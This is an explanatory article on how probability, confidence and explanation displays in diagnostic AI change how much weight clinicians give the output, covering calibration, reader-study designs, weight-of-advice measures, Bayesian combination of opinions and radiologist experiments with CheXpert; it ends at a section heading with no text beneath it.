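# How probability, confidence and explanation displays change the weight clinicians give to diagnostic AI

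## What a diagnostic AI can show and how reliance on it is measured

Diagnostic artificial intelligence (AI) is software that estimates, from a medical image or other patient data, which disease a patient has. In medical imaging, a clinician usually weighs the output against their own reading of the image and then makes the diagnosis. The same prediction can be shown as a single word, a row of percentages or a coloured overlay on the image, and this choice of display, or output format, may change what the clinician does with the prediction. A good display would lead clinicians to follow correct output more often without leading them to follow wrong output more often. Judging whether a display does this requires knowing what its numbers mean and how the experiment measured reliance.

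### One lesion, seven displays

A patient has a brown, irregular spot on their back, photographed through a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light source. A classifier, an AI that sorts images into fixed categories, has learned to recognize seven diagnoses by training on HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 such photographs. Two thirds of them show ordinary moles. The classifier's output for this spot could take any of the following forms, shown with invented figures.

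| Display | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|
| Top-one label | "Melanoma" |
| Malignancy score | "Malignant: 66%" |
| Multiclass probabilities | Melanoma 62%, mole 24%, benign keratosis 9%, basal cell carcinoma 3%, actinic keratosis 1%, dermatofibroma 1%, vascular lesion under 1% |
| Displayed confidence | "Melanoma (confidence 62%)" or "Melanoma (moderate confidence)" |
| Saliency map (heatmap) or box | The photograph with a red patch, or a rectangle, over the lesion's dark edge |
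| Similar-case retrieval | Past photographs that resemble this one, each with its known diagnosis |
| Written rationale | "Asymmetric lesion with an irregular border and several colours, which favours melanoma" |

The first four rows come from one calculation. The last layer of the network produces a raw number s_c for each diagnosis c, and a formula called softmax turns these numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. The fraction for diagnosis c is exp(s_c) divided by the sum of exp(s_k) over all seven diagnoses. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) produced their multiclass probabilities this way in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*. The diagnosis with the largest fraction becomes the top-one label, and that fraction is often the displayed confidence. The 66% is the sum of the fractions for the three diagnoses that count as malignant (melanoma, basal cell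 carcinoma and actinic keratosis).

Each simplification removes information. A clinician who sees "66% malignant" cannot tell that the most likely alternative is an ordinary mole. A cut-off that turns the score into a yes or no removes even more. *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis (PROVE-AI study)* (Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues, 2023) tested a melanoma algorithm at a New York cancer centre with a cut-off meant to catch 95% of melanomas. According to the review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026), the algorithm caught 96.8% of melanomas but cleared only 37.4% of other lesions, so roughly six in ten lesions that were not melanoma would be labelled positive.

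A heatmap marks the parts of an image that influenced the AI's prediction. Grad-CAM, the most common method, measures how strongly the score for one diagnosis responds to each region in a late layer of the network and overlays the result on the image. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) found that 20 of 51 studies in which clinicians judged AI explanations used Grad-CAM. Other methods cover parts of the image in turn and record how the prediction changes. A heatmap doesn't show which feature of the marked region the network responded to, such as colour, texture or a hair lying across the skin. Boxes around suspicious areas usually come from a detection model, which learns to output the coordinates of each area.

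To show similar cases, Tschandl and colleagues compared the list of numbers the network uses internally to represent the patient's image with the lists for the HAM10000 images, and displayed the four closest images from each of the seven diagnoses. Clinicians had to judge for themselves which group the patient's lesion most resembled.

A written rationale typically comes from a vision-language model, which takes in an image and generates text word by word. This process does not guarantee that the rationale describes how the model reached its diagnosis. Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, found that two of three such models performed worse when they also received structured information about the patient, so a rationale that cites a patient's details does not show that those details improved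 the diagnosis.

### When a score is a probability

Softmax fractions look like probabilities because the formula makes them lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, whatever the input. *Sample Efficient Learning of Image-Based Diagnostic Classifiers Using Probabilistic Labels* (2021) points to evidence that modern networks, trained in the usual way, produce fractions that do not match real frequencies. The problem is older than these networks. Chen, Sahiner and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) note in *Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease* (2016) that classifier scores rank patients on an arbitrary scale. A patient with a score of 90 is on average more likely to be ill than one with 55, but how likely remains unclear, even if the scores are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

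The missing property is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80% of the cases it scores at 80% have the disease. The next table shows 500 invented lesions, in five groups of 100, scored by a classifier that overstates risk.

| Raw score | Malignant lesions among the 100 | Score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|
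| 20% | 6 | 6% |
| 40% | 18 | 18% |
| 60% | 35 | 35% |
| 80% | 58 | 58% |
| 95% | 84 | 84% |

Expected calibration error is the usual summary of calibration. It is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed rates, weighted by group size. Here it is 18.8 percentage points for the raw scores and zero after recalibration.

Recalibration leaves the groups in the same order, so it does not change discrimination, the ability to tell diseased from healthy cases. Researchers measure discrimination by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. The AUC for these lesions is 0.83 in both columns. Accuracy, the share of correct labels, can change because it depends on a cut-off. If everything above 50% counts as malignant, accuracy is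 71% with the raw scores and 77% with the recalibrated ones, because the third group crosses the cut-off. Software that gave every lesion the same 40%, roughly the overall share of malignant ones here, would be well calibrated but useless, because it could not tell malignant lesions from benign ones.

Real classifiers show the same split between accuracy and calibration. In *Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification with Swin Transformer and Clinical Metadata Fusion*, Pathirana, Munasinghe and Alwis (2026) trained a network on HAM10000. It labelled 92.55% of test images correctly, but its expected calibration error was 5.18%. They then applied temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before the softmax step. Their constant was about 2.5, which would reduce a 95% probability in a two-way choice to 76%. The calibration error fell to 0.91% overall but was still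 4.4% for melanoma.

Those figures describe test images from the same collection as the training images. In *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025) tested the three best entries in a 2020 melanoma-detection contest and found that such models often overestimate risk and lose calibration on new datasets. A change in how common the disease is can be enough to make a model lose calibration. About one in six lesions in PROVE-AI was a melanoma, so a score calibrated there would overstate the risk in a practice where only one in fifty is.

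Clinicians can rarely check any of this. *Deep learning in the early diagnosis of acute aortic dissection* (2026), a review of AI that looks for tears in the wall of the body's main artery, found only one study that reported calibration. Discounting a displayed percentage is therefore a mistake only when the number is known to be reliable for the patients being assessed, and experiments on discounting need to establish that first.

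### How reader studies work

Much of the evidence on displays comes from reader studies, in which clinicians diagnose a fixed set of cases under different conditions, such as with and without AI output. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (2023) describes the form that device makers typically use, in which several readers interpret many cases and the statistics allow for variation among both. Investigators often show the image without the patient's history and add extra diseased cases when the disease is rare. These choices make it easier to detect a difference between conditions, but the results are a weaker guide to how well clinicians perform in practice. Adding diseased cases also affects probability displays, because a score calibrated on ordinary patients understates risk in the enriched set. The readers in *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer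 Screening* knew that their set contained extra cancers but not how many, so they could not correct for this.

In a sequential study, clinicians commit to a diagnosis, then see the AI output and may revise. Tschandl and colleagues used this design to compare displays for skin lesions. The two answers come close together, so every change of mind is visible. But clinicians also get a second look at the image, which may help on its own and so make the AI seem more useful than it is. They may also be slower to abandon an answer they have already written down, which would hide some of the AI's influence. A control group that looks twice without AI would account for the effect of the second look.

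In a crossover study, each clinician reads the same cases with and without AI, with a washout period in between that is long enough to forget them. In *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software*, on prostate cancer, each of 16 radiologists read 30 cases, half with AI and half without, and swapped the halves four weeks later. The swap spreads practice effects evenly over both conditions. In *Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Detecting Chest Pathologies*, which had no swap, three readers read every X-ray unaided and then again with AI a month later, so any gain could be due to the software or to practice. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, found washout periods from one week to six months, and four studies that did not report how they dealt with re-reading.

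Between-group randomization gives each clinician only one display, so nobody can remember a case from another condition or carry over habits from another display. However, chance differences in skill between the groups can be mistaken for effects of the display unless the groups are large. Few studies recruit enough clinicians for that. The median number of clinicians was ten in the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed.

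The instructions given to readers matter in every study design. Before the experiment in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, readers saw five cases in which the AI was right, chosen partly to build trust, and were told to look at the AI's marks before the scan. Deference measured under these conditions may not apply to clinicians who look at the scan first.

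### Counting reliance

The simplest measure is the accuracy of the final decisions. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found that 16 of 22 studies of reliance on AI used this measure. It cannot show how clinicians reached their decisions, and to show that, an experiment has to separate correct from incorrect advice. Under-reliance is rejecting or discounting correct AI output. Over-reliance, or harmful deference, is following incorrect AI output when the clinician would otherwise have been right. Appropriate reliance is following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Some researchers count any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, even when the clinician had already made the same mistake, so over-reliance rates are hard to compare across papers.

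Suppose clinicians first judge 100 lesions malignant and want to biopsy them, but the AI classifies all 100 as benign. Seventy of the lesions are harmless and thirty are melanomas. The clinicians then make the following decisions under two different displays of the AI output.

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, clinician follows (biopsy avoided) | 56 | 44 |
| AI right, clinician overrides (needless biopsy) | 14 | 26 |
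| AI wrong, clinician follows (melanoma missed) | 16 | 4 |
| AI wrong, clinician overrides (melanoma caught) | 14 | 26 |
| Correct decisions | 70 | 70 |

Overall accuracy rises from 30% before clinicians see the AI output to 70% with either display. However, clinicians abandon a correct melanoma diagnosis in sixteen patients with display A and in four with display B. Display B leads to twelve more needless biopsies than display A, a trade most patients would probably accept.

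Two ratios measure this difference. As *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calculates it, relative AI reliance is the share of clinicians' initial errors that they correct when the AI is right (80% for A and 63% for B). Relative self-reliance is the share of initially correct answers that they keep when the AI is wrong (47% for A and 87% for B). Both ratios require the clinician's own first answer. Sequential studies record it directly. Crossover studies take it from a reading weeks earlier or later, so a clinician's ordinary inconsistency can look like a response to the AI. Between-group studies without a first reading can only compare averages.

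Pooling right and wrong advice into one reliance score can mislead, because when an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will tend to raise the score. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding explanations to AI advice raised the pooled score, called appropriate reliance, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%), and the explanations' effect on how often people followed advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice.

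Switching is all or nothing, whereas a clinician who gives a probability can move part of the way. Weight of advice measures how far:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

A dermatologist who puts the chance of melanoma at 30%, sees an AI figure of 70% and moves to 40% has given the advice a weight of (40 − 30)/(70 − 30), or 0.25. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it fully. The measure comes from research on advice in general. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets and found that people moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose description suggested low quality, 37% towards neutral ones and 48% towards those who seemed good. Clinicians can therefore be expected to discount a diagnostic AI's advice somewhat, even if they have nothing against software.

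An average of this measure can hide different patterns of reliance. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) points out that a mean of 0.3 can describe someone who always moves a little toward the advice, or someone who ignores it 70% of the time and adopts it completely the other 30%. In a clinic, the second pattern could change the diagnosis for three patients out of ten, while the first might change none.

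The formula is also unreliable when the AI and the clinician nearly agree. If their figures are identical, the denominator is zero. If the clinician starts at 70%, the AI figure is 75% and the clinician ends at 85%, the weight is 3. Researchers commonly cut values above 1 back to 1, as in *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, on the ground that nobody should give advice more than full weight. This is reasonable for estimates of the distance between two cities, but less so for probabilities, because two independent pieces of evidence pointing the same way can justify more certainty than either alone.

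Weight of advice also doesn't measure whether the advice was good, and few studies so far have deliberately shown clinicians wrong output to test how they respond. Of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, 34 explicitly measured effects on diagnostic decisions, but only six explicitly tested whether explanations make clinicians more or less likely to accept an AI's mistakes.

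## Theory: how much weight a calibrated probability deserves

Weight of advice measures how far a clinician moved towards an AI's figure. Judging whether they moved far enough requires a standard for combining two opinions about one patient. Bayes' rule, the rule of probability theory for updating on new evidence, provides one. Under this rule, the correct estimate can lie outside the range between the two opinions, and a perfectly calibrated probability sometimes deserves little weight.

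### Adding evidence in log-odds

The odds of a disease are p/(1−p), so a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a finding turns up in patients with the disease than in patients without it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log-odds after the finding = log-odds before + log of the likelihood ratio

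Suppose 10% of the patients sent for a certain X-ray have the disease. A clinician reads one patient's image and estimates a 20% chance of disease. A calibrated AI gives the same patient an 80% chance.

| | Probability | Odds | Log-odds | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 1/9 | −2.2 | |
| Clinician's reading | 20% | 1/4 | −1.4 | 2.25 |
| AI output | 80% | 4 | 1.4 | 36 |
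| Both, if independent | 90% | 9 | 2.2 | 81 |

Combining the clinician's 20% with the AI's 80% gives 90%, which is higher than either estimate. Both estimates are above the 10% base rate, so both are evidence for the disease, though the clinician's reading is weak evidence and the AI output is strong evidence. In log-odds, the base rate is −2.2, the clinician's reading adds 0.8 and the AI output adds 3.6. The total is 2.2, or 90%. A clinician who moved from 20% to 90%, rather than to the 50% average, would be right to do so, with a weight of advice of 1.17.

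The calculation assumes that the clinician's and the AI's estimates are independent given the true diagnosis. Among patients who have the disease, knowing the clinician's estimate must not help predict the AI's, and the same must hold among patients who don't have it. A blood test and an X-ray may come close to meeting this assumption, but two readings of one X-ray usually don't, because both rely on the same image.

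The clinician's 20% and the AI's 80% do not by themselves determine the combined probability, which is lower when the two estimates share evidence. Suppose the clinician's likelihood ratio of 2.25 combines 1.5 for a hazy patch on the image with 1.5 for the patient's cough, and the AI's output already reflects the patch. The output then adds a factor of only 36/1.5 = 24 to what the clinician knows, so the odds become 24/4 = 6, or 86%. If the clinician's whole estimate came from the patch, the output adds a factor of 16 and the combined probability is 80%, so the clinician should adopt the AI's figure. If the clinician recognizes that the patch is a harmless skin fold, has allowed for it, and knows that the fold produced the AI's high score, the output adds nothing and the estimate should stay at 20%.

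### Over-reaction, under-reaction and double counting

People do not follow Bayes' rule exactly, and the economist David Grether proposed in 1980 to describe their departures from it by putting a weight on each term. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, adapted his model to radiologists who see AI predictions:

final log-odds = b × (log likelihood ratio of the AI output) + d × (log-odds from the clinician's own reading)

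The base rate enters through the second term. A clinician who follows Bayes' rule has b = 1 and d = 1, and uses the likelihood ratio of the AI output conditional on the evidence they have already seen.

Automation neglect means b < d: the clinician gives the AI's evidence less weight than their own. Automation bias is the reverse, b > d. If d stays at 1 and the readings are independent, the clinician in the example ends at 38% with b = 0.25, at 60% with b = 0.5 and at 98% with b = 1.5, instead of the correct 90%. Both terms compare one weight with the other. Someone with b = d = 0.5 shrinks everything towards even odds but favours neither source. (For radiologists, Agarwal and colleagues estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88.)

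Signal dependence neglect is a mistake about the likelihood ratio itself. The clinician uses the ratio that the AI output would have for someone who had not seen the image, and so treats the output as new evidence. In the example, this means using 36 when the correct factor is 24 or 16. The two mistakes can occur together and partly cancel. When the correct answer is 80%, a clinician who ignores the overlap but gives the AI a weight of 0.77 reaches that answer by luck. The overlap may be larger or smaller for the next patient, and the same weight will then give the wrong answer.

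### When seeing the AI output makes decisions worse

Clinicians' beliefs affect patients through the decisions clinicians make. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, a clinician orders treatment or follow-up when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false positive divided by the harm of a false negative. If missing the disease is twice as bad as a needless follow-up, the threshold is odds of 1 to 2, which is a probability of 33%.

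More information can't lower the expected quality of decisions for a clinician who follows Bayes' rule. Agarwal and colleagues proved that this also holds for a clinician whose only mistake is automation neglect, provided that d = 1. Such a clinician moves their estimate in the right direction, but not far enough. If their estimate crosses the threshold, the correct estimate does too, so any decision they change should have changed. The clinician in the example, who starts at 20% and should reach 90%, would reach 60% with b = 0.5 and correctly order the follow-up. With b = 0.1 they would reach only 26% and not order it, which wastes the AI output but leaves the patient no worse off than if the clinician had never seen it. The guarantee holds only on average, since a justified change of decision can still turn out wrong for a particular patient.

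Automation bias carries no such guarantee. Suppose an AI output has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which should raise the clinician's estimate from 20% to 27%. A clinician who counts that evidence twice (b = 2) reaches 36% and crosses the threshold for a follow-up that the evidence doesn't support. The danger is greatest with moderately informative outputs, because strong evidence would justify crossing the threshold anyway.

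The condition d = 1 matters because a clinician with a lower d revises their estimate without evidence. An AI output equal to the 10% base rate is uninformative, but a clinician at 25% with d = 0.5 would still move to 37% after seeing it, past the threshold. With d at 0.88 the problem is small, because an uninformative output would change the decisions only of clinicians whose own estimate was already between about 31% and 33%.

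Neglecting dependence is more dangerous, because it can move the clinician's estimate in the wrong direction. For example, a clinician might see 400 patients whose X-rays show a similar shadow and give each a 25% chance of disease, and 100 of them do have it. The AI output is usually high when a shadow like this is disease, so only 10 of the 100 diseased patients get an output of about 20%, compared with 75 of the 300 healthy patients. An output of 20% is therefore reassuring for these patients, and the correct estimate falls to 10 in 85, or 12%. A clinician who forgets that the AI read the same shadow notices only that 20% is double the 10% base rate, multiplies their odds by 2.25 and arrives at 43%. They then order a follow-up that they would rightly have skipped without the AI. With b = 0.25 they would arrive at 29%, which is below the threshold for a follow-up but still higher than their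 initial 25%, when the estimate should have fallen.

Agarwal and colleagues proved that such harmful cases are possible for any positive b and d and any threshold. The proof doesn't establish how common these cases are, which depends on the software and the patients, but it does mean that telling clinicians to trust the AI more or less cannot remove the problem. Clinicians would need to know what the output adds to their own reading, and a percentage alone doesn't show that.

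### Why calibration over all cases does not settle one case

Calibration is a property of a group of cases. If a calibrated AI scores 100 cases at 80%, and 80 of them are diseased, those 100 cases can be grouped according to the clinician's opinion.

| Clinician's own view | Cases | Diseased | Share diseased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also suspects disease | 60 | 58 | 97% |
| Doubts it | 40 | 22 | 55% |
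| All cases scored 80% | 100 | 80 | 80% |

The displayed 80% is accurate for the group as a whole but not for either half. A clinician who doubts the diagnosis and lowers it to 55% is not making a mistake. Someone who compared only the displayed and final figures would record the change as a failure to trust a reliable AI.

Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that a probability is calibrated with respect to some way of grouping cases, and that finer groupings set a stricter standard. If all patients form one group, software that gives every patient the base rate is calibrated. Under the finest grouping, the software would have to give the right probability for every distinguishable patient. A clinician who has information that the software lacks is grouping patients more finely in at least one respect.

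Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that any fixed rule for turning two parties' calibrated probabilities into a yes or no can be less accurate than the weaker party alone, unless the rule in effect always defers to the same party. Averaging the probabilities and going with whoever is more confident can both fail in this way. The only exception is a calibrated party who is completely certain, at 0% or 100%, whom it is always safe to follow.

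| AI output | Clinician's estimate | Cases | Diseased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 40 |
| 80% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 80% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 40 | 20 |

The AI and the clinician are both calibrated. Each gives a disease probability of 80% to 50 of the 100 cases, 40 of which are diseased, and 40% to the remaining 50, 20 of which are diseased. If each calls every case above 50% diseased, each is right in 70 cases. They disagree on 20 cases, all of which are healthy. Following the more confident party, or averaging the two probabilities, means calling all 20 diseased and getting only 60 cases right. A clinician who had learned from experience that such disputed cases are always healthy would get 80 right.

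The example is contrived, which is acceptable for a counterexample, but the theorem does not show how often real clinicians and software behave like this. Peng and colleagues argue that successful methods of pooling opinions rely either on independence or on a record of how the parties' predictions and the outcomes varied together. A clinician reading the same image as the AI is not independent of it, and the usual probability display does not include such a record.

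The same difficulty arises when software combines the two judgements. Nalisnick and colleagues analysed an existing method that multiplies the AI's probability for each diagnosis by how often the human gives their present answer when that diagnosis is true. The method assumes that the human's answer and the AI's output are independent given the true diagnosis. They proved that the combined probability does not in general preserve the human's calibration, and that it becomes less calibrated as the AI approaches the best possible reading of the shared data.

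### Human-aligned calibration

Most people would treat a higher AI probability as more reason to act, whatever their own view. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) call a decision rule monotone if higher confidence, whether the AI's or the person's, never turns a decision to act into a decision not to. They prove that in some cases every monotone rule falls short of the best available rule, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated and the person's confidence rises with the true risk.

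The 100 cases in the last table are an example. Suppose a missed disease counts as a loss of 2 and a needless treatment as a loss of 1. The policy with the lowest total loss, 20, is to treat when both figures are 80% or both are 40% (half of the patients at 40% and 40% are ill), and not to treat when the figures disagree. But this means treating a patient at 40% and 40% while sending home one for whom the AI figure is 80%, which no sensible clinician would do on purpose. The best monotone policies have a total loss of 40.

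The missing property is human alignment, which holds if the true rate of disease never falls as the AI's confidence and the clinician's own confidence both rise. When alignment holds, some monotone rule is optimal, so clinicians can make the best decisions while following their natural habit of becoming readier to diagnose disease as either confidence rises. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez showed that when alignment holds only approximately, the best monotone rule falls short of the optimum by an amount at most proportional to the size of the violation. Confidence values that are both aligned and calibrated in the ordinary sense satisfy human-aligned calibration.

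They also showed a way to achieve it, called multicalibration, which calibrates the AI separately within each level of the person's own confidence. For the 100 cases scored at 80%, the software would display 97% when the clinician already suspects the disease and 55% when they doubt it. Clinicians would have to enter their own estimate before seeing the AI's, and two clinicians who disagreed about an image could see different figures for it. Developers would also need enough past cases at every level of confidence, each with a clinician's unaided estimate and a confirmed diagnosis.

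The first evidence came from Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, who reanalysed 15,063 judgements by 471 people on four tasks: dating paintings, spotting sarcasm, recognizing cities and guessing incomes from census data. Participants' confidence rose with the AI's, as the theory assumes. They did better with AI advice than alone on all four tasks, but they beat the AI only on the city task, where alignment was closest. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez advise caution because the tasks differ in much besides alignment.

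*Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) later varied alignment within one task. Its 703 participants, who were not recruited as clinicians, guessed the colour of a card drawn from a pile of 65 after seeing 21 of the cards. They then saw a calibrated AI probability and could revise their guess. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards participants saw. When the first guess was not the best one, participants in the two well-aligned groups switched to the best one at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the poorly aligned group. When the first guess was already the best, participants in the well-aligned groups kept it 1 to 2 points less often.

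That comparison mixes two effects, because the groups differed in their own evidence as well as in alignment. The fourth group is more informative for display design. Its members saw cards chosen in the same way as in the poorly aligned group, but the researchers had multicalibrated the AI's figures against other players' confidence, which cut the average alignment error by about two thirds. Good final guesses rose by about 2 percentage points whether the first guess had been good or bad, but the evidence was strong only for participants whose first guess was good. This small gain came in a card game, and a similar or larger clinical benefit remains a conjecture.

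Alignment may matter more over time, because without it a clinician has to learn the right decision for every pairing of their own confidence with the AI's. In the card game, with four levels of the player's confidence and thirteen of the AI's, that is 52 pairings. Alignment reduces this to four cut-offs, one for each level of the player's confidence. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) turned this intuition into mathematical bounds on a learner's losses during learning. They then ran learning algorithms on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Algorithms that assumed the right decision depends on a cut-off learned faster on every task except the census task, where the assumption failed badly. These simulations also assumed that the learner finds out the truth after every case. Dermatologists seldom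 do, because a lesion usually gets no laboratory diagnosis unless someone biopsies it.

### Good reasons to discount, and mistakes

A clinician may have good reasons for a final estimate that stays well short of the AI's. Each reason calls for a particular correction, so these reasons can be distinguished from a general reluctance to use the software.

Private information is the most obvious reason. The algorithm that Agarwal and colleagues gave to radiologists used only the chest X-ray. A white area on an X-ray can be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, pneumonia is likely, and without a cough, cancer becomes more likely. A radiologist who knows the history should add this evidence to the AI's, so their final probability will be higher than the displayed one in some patients and lower in others. This does not justify a low b, because whatever evidence the AI adds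 still deserves full weight alongside the clinician's own.

Correcting for a different prevalence shifts all the AI's probabilities by the same amount in log-odds. In the earlier example, a melanoma score is calibrated where one lesion in six is a melanoma but used where one in fifty is. A displayed 50% means odds of 1. Dividing by the old base-rate odds of 1/5 gives a likelihood ratio of 5, and multiplying by the new odds of 1/49 gives odds of about 0.10, or a probability of 9%. This calculation assumes that melanomas and harmless lesions look the same in both places. The correction lowers every score, including reassuring ones, whereas a clinician with a low b would raise a reassuring score towards their own estimate. Clinicians who sense that the software "overcalls" may therefore be right but correct for it wrongly by giving its scores less weight.

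When clinicians don't know how well the software is calibrated locally, caution is justified even if the software turns out to be excellent. If a clinician thinks it equally likely that lesions scored at 80% are malignant 80% of the time or 58% of the time, they should read the score as 69%. If the software overstates its certainty, shrinking all its log-odds by the same factor can be exactly right. Temperature scaling does this by dividing the log-odds by a constant, so a constant of 2.5 multiplies them by 0.4. A clinician who habitually gives uncalibrated scores a weight well below 1 is doing something similar by instinct. This reason for discounting no longer applies once a hospital has checked the scores on its own patients and recalibrated them.

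When one kind of error is more harmful than the other, a clinician can be right to act against the AI's label while giving its probability full weight. If a missed melanoma is 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy, a biopsy is justified when the probability of melanoma exceeds 5%. Suppose the base rate is 10%, the clinician's estimate is 20%, the AI's is 3%, and the two readings are independent. The correct combined estimate is 6.5%, so the clinician should do the biopsy. If the lesion proves harmless, a study that counts decisions will classify the biopsy as under-reliance, although the clinician did not discount the AI's evidence. Experiments that collect probabilities as well as decisions can distinguish discounting the AI's probability from applying a low biopsy threshold.

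None of these reasons justifies giving less weight to a locally calibrated probability merely because it is not the clinician's own estimate. They also do not justify averaging two percentages without regard to the base rate, or treating agreement between two readings of the same image as independent confirmation.

Clinicians can also give their own probability estimates too much weight. Giving their own log-odds full weight is correct only if their probabilities are calibrated, and people's often are not. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged whether white blood cells were cancerous. At the start, their probabilities were so extreme that calibrating them meant multiplying the log-odds by a little under 0.3, which turns a stated 95% into about 70%. Participants then practised with one of three displays of the same AI, which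 was right 94% of the time. Those who saw its original, overcautious probabilities were better calibrated when they later worked without it, but those who saw well-calibrated probabilities or labels alone did not improve detectably.

The participants were novices, and the experiment tested what they had learned, not how they used the AI's advice. It does show that the figure that best describes a model can differ from the one most useful to the person reading it. Attempts to offset under-reaction by exaggerating the displayed probability are based on the same idea, but they would mislead a clinician who already gives the AI full weight.

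## Belief experiments: how much weight radiologists give AI probabilities

Exaggerating a displayed probability could only help if clinicians under-react to it. To test whether they do, Agarwal and colleagues showed 227 radiologists chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities and asked each time how likely various findings were. Because the radiologists answered in probabilities, the researchers could measure how much the AI's figures changed their beliefs and whether the change was justified.

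### Four conditions and three designs

The 324 cases came from Stanford University's healthcare system. Depending on the condition, radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI output, with the clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or with both. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 neural network trained on 224,316 X-rays. It displayed a list of percentages, one for each finding, without a heatmap or an explanation. Unlike the softmax fractions of a skin-lesion classifier, these percentages need not add up to 100, because a patient can have several findings at once.

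For each finding, the radiologists set a slider between 0% and 100%. Unless they ruled the finding out, they also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a white area in the lungs) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (a change in the heart or the central part of the chest).

| Design | Radiologists | Cases each | Comparison |
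|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cases | 159 | 60 | Different cases in each condition |
| Repeated cases | 33 | 60 | Every case in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart |
| Two passes | 35 | 50 | Every case first without AI, then with it |

The separate-cases design prevents memory of a case from affecting later answers, but no radiologist assesses the same patient both with and without AI. In the other two designs they do, so the estimates of how radiologists weigh AI evidence come from the 68 participants in those designs. Radiologists in the repeated-cases design might still remember an earlier AI figure, although figures from a previous session had no visible effect on later answers. In the two-pass design, an answer could change because of the second look rather than the AI.

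Most chest findings have no definitive test, and doctors mainly order further tests for patients they already suspect are ill. Agarwal and colleagues therefore judged accuracy against a panel of five experienced chest radiologists, who read every X-ray along with the clinical history. A finding counted as present if the panel's average probability exceeded 50%.

### Closer to the AI but no more accurate

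Measured against the panel's standard, the AI had an AUC of 0.85 and outperformed 78% of the radiologists. Combining a radiologist's unaided probability with the AI's in a formula raised the AUC to 0.88, so each probability contained information that the other lacked.

Seeing the AI's percentages reduced the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18.3%, but the radiologists' answers came no closer to the panel's verdicts. Their average error was 22.6 percentage points with only the X-ray, and adding the AI output changed it by +0.3 points, with a standard error of 0.4. Clinical history reduced the error by 0.9 points, or 4%. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain why the AI output didn't improve accuracy. According to Rajpurkar (2024), in *Reporting Summary*, a pilot had pointed to a gain of 1.5 percentage points in accuracy, and 4,000 or more readings would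 be enough to detect a gain of that size. The main analysis used 41,920 assessments.

The average combines opposite effects. When the AI put the probability below 20%, radiologists lowered their own estimates, which moved closer to the panel's. When its output was in the middle of the range, their estimates moved further from the panel's and they made more wrong decisions. For outputs between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their probabilities, although correct updating would have lowered them. Outputs above 80% were too rare to support a firm conclusion.

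Agarwal and colleagues also sorted cases by the radiologist's unaided estimate. The AI helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that a finding was absent. These results are weaker evidence than those from sorting by the AI's output, because the same unaided estimate is used to sort the cases and to measure the AI's effect. A radiologist who by chance gives an unusually low figure on one reading tends to give a higher one on the next, with or without AI. Sorting by the AI's output avoids this problem because the output for a given X-ray never changes.

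If uncertain outputs do harm, one remedy is not to display them. Agarwal and colleagues calculated which cases of suspected airspace opacity should go to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone or to a radiologist with AI. Even when they counted a missed diagnosis as very harmful, the best policy involved a radiologist in only 51% of cases, and in most of those the radiologist did not see the AI output. But radiologists could learn that a missing output means the AI's prediction was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that assigning cases this way may change what radiologists expect about a case, but leave this question to later work.

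### From slider positions to weights

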